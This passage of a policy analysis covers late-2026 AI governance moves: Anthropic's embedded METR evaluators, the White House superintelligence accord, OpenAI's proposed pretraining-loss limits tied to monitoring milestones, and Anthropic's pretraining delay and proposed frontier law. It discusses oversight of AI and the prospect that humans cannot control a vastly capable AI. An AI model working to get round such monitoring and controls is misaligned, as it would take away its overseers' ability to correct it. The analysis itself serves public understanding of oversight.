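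Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority that can give the bank orders, whereas METR can only publish. Large banks also get whole teams of examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", though he would still rather have them there than not.

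METR has used its access to review Anthropic's internal data and interview staff. Its researchers estimated that the company's models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's own help explained much of the increase, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The estimate covers a narrower kind of progress than the doubling in Anthropic's scaling policy, so it does not show that the company has crossed that threshold, but outsiders can now compare Anthropic's judgment with a figure the company did not produce.

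### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company would suffer only embarrassment if an auditor found that it had broken its commitments.

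The accord's main strength is that it includes companies whose leaders had not asked to slow down. Two weeks earlier, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. That delay shows that a company can hold back on its own, but not that it would keep doing so while losing customers to competitors.

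Trump's opposition matters more, because Amodei's second and third steps need the US government. Days before the signing, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. He was willing to ask companies to inspect themselves but not to make them slow down.

### OpenAI's limit on pretraining

OpenAI's most specific proposal concerns pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on how well a model does this. OpenAI measures it by the average loss on text kept out of training:

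loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next, and N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the logarithm of perplexity, which OpenAI reports, is the loss. Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens was about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means it was about 47%.

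Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross a first limit on loss until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. He did not say what the limit should be. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to solve open mathematical problems about 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be.

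Pachocki acknowledged weaknesses in the measure. Developers use different data, which makes their figures hard to compare, and chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without reducing its loss. The second problem is serious. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed most of the progress in between, which came from reasoning and other training after the initial stage. Pachocki wants to use other measures as well, and a limit would have to rely heavily on them.

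Publishing the figures was still a real concession, because they show competitors where OpenAI stands. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and critic of the company, thanked Pachocki for sharing more than Anthropic had. No other developer had agreed to the limit when The Vanguard USA published *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

Altman and Brockman broadened the proposal on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow, but developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. In a post reproduced by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called this a high-level idea whose details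 will matter a lot. The missing details include who would enforce the limits.

### Anthropic's delay and its proposed law

Amodei published his second essay the same day. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now wants a law for developers at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, summarises what it would require:

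- risk assessments before a developer trains a new frontier model, uses it internally or releases it;
- tests and audits by a government agency or a body it licenses;
- embedded evaluators;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the agency could extend, before a much more capable model helps to improve the next one;
- safety and security standards that rise with a model's capabilities.

Under Amodei's plan, the authorities could block training, internal use or release. This goes well beyond OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the government evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. Amodei's plan would also cover models that a developer never releases.

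The waiting period would limit how often AI can build its own successor, but not how much more capable each successor can be. If each new model has to wait 90 days before it helps build the next, there can be at most four generations a year, however fast the research becomes. A 60-day wait allows six. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would allow 26, so for now it mainly gives staff some time to study each new model. Work on safety and security is exempt.

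Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and the company wanted to improve security and alignment first. Anthropic is continuing small-scale research, has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, though it would take nearly nine such delays to add up to a year.

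Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. METR's staff may be able to check the new date, given their access. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so it probably did postpone something. Investors did not seem worried about the cost of the delay. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the essay, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

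| Measure | Whom it binds | Who can check | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff letter | Nobody | Nobody needs to | Nothing |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic, by its own commitment | METR | METR can publish but not intervene |
| OpenAI's matching pledge | OpenAI, through agreements with four assessors | The assessors, with more limited access | They can publish after OpenAI's redactions |
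| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | An outside auditor | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic, by its own decision | Possibly METR | No stated penalty |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Not specified |
| Amodei's proposed law | Developers at or near the frontier, if Congress passes it | An agency, licensed auditors and embedded evaluators | The authorities could block training, internal use or release |

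Only the proposed law would let outsiders stop a company, and some opponents dislike that power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that Amodei had thought hard about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also feared that the leading companies would write rules to keep others out. Regulators do make mistakes, and companies do lobby for rules that suit them. But companies now judge their own systems, and they have a much stronger financial interest in the result than regulators do.

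Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries instead that the rules will be too weak. He supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that would be hard for a determined company to game. He also thinks the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### What the extra time is for

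Much of what the companies propose appears to give their existing technical plans more time rather than change them. Amodei wants companies to use the time gained for operational excellence, alignment, interpretability and testing, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. The first limit OpenAI proposes would end once monitoring was good enough. OpenAI also asked for shared standards without giving up its 2028 target for an automated AI researcher.

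Treating alignment as a technical problem is not in itself solutionism, because a developer can do so and still think that only governments can create the conditions for solving it. Critics can't fairly accuse the companies of overlooking regulation when the companies are asking for it.

Some of what OpenAI's leaders now write changes the plan. Pachocki expects AI to help considerably with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to permit speeding up pretraining as much as AI could, so he does not treat that help as a reason to go at full speed. Altman and Brockman go further and write that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. OpenAI's leaders now say, in effect, that success at the Superalignment team's task would not by itself justify building a system without limits.

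Amodei has changed less in this respect. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely or how he would find out that he was wrong. This is a fair objection, especially after Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence. But Amodei would let an outside authority overrule him, while OpenAI's November proposals name no one who could overrule Altman.

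A company loses little by asking for a law that the president opposes, so the voluntary steps are better evidence of what its leaders are prepared to give up. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its security and alignment work by January, though for now the company alone will make that decision.
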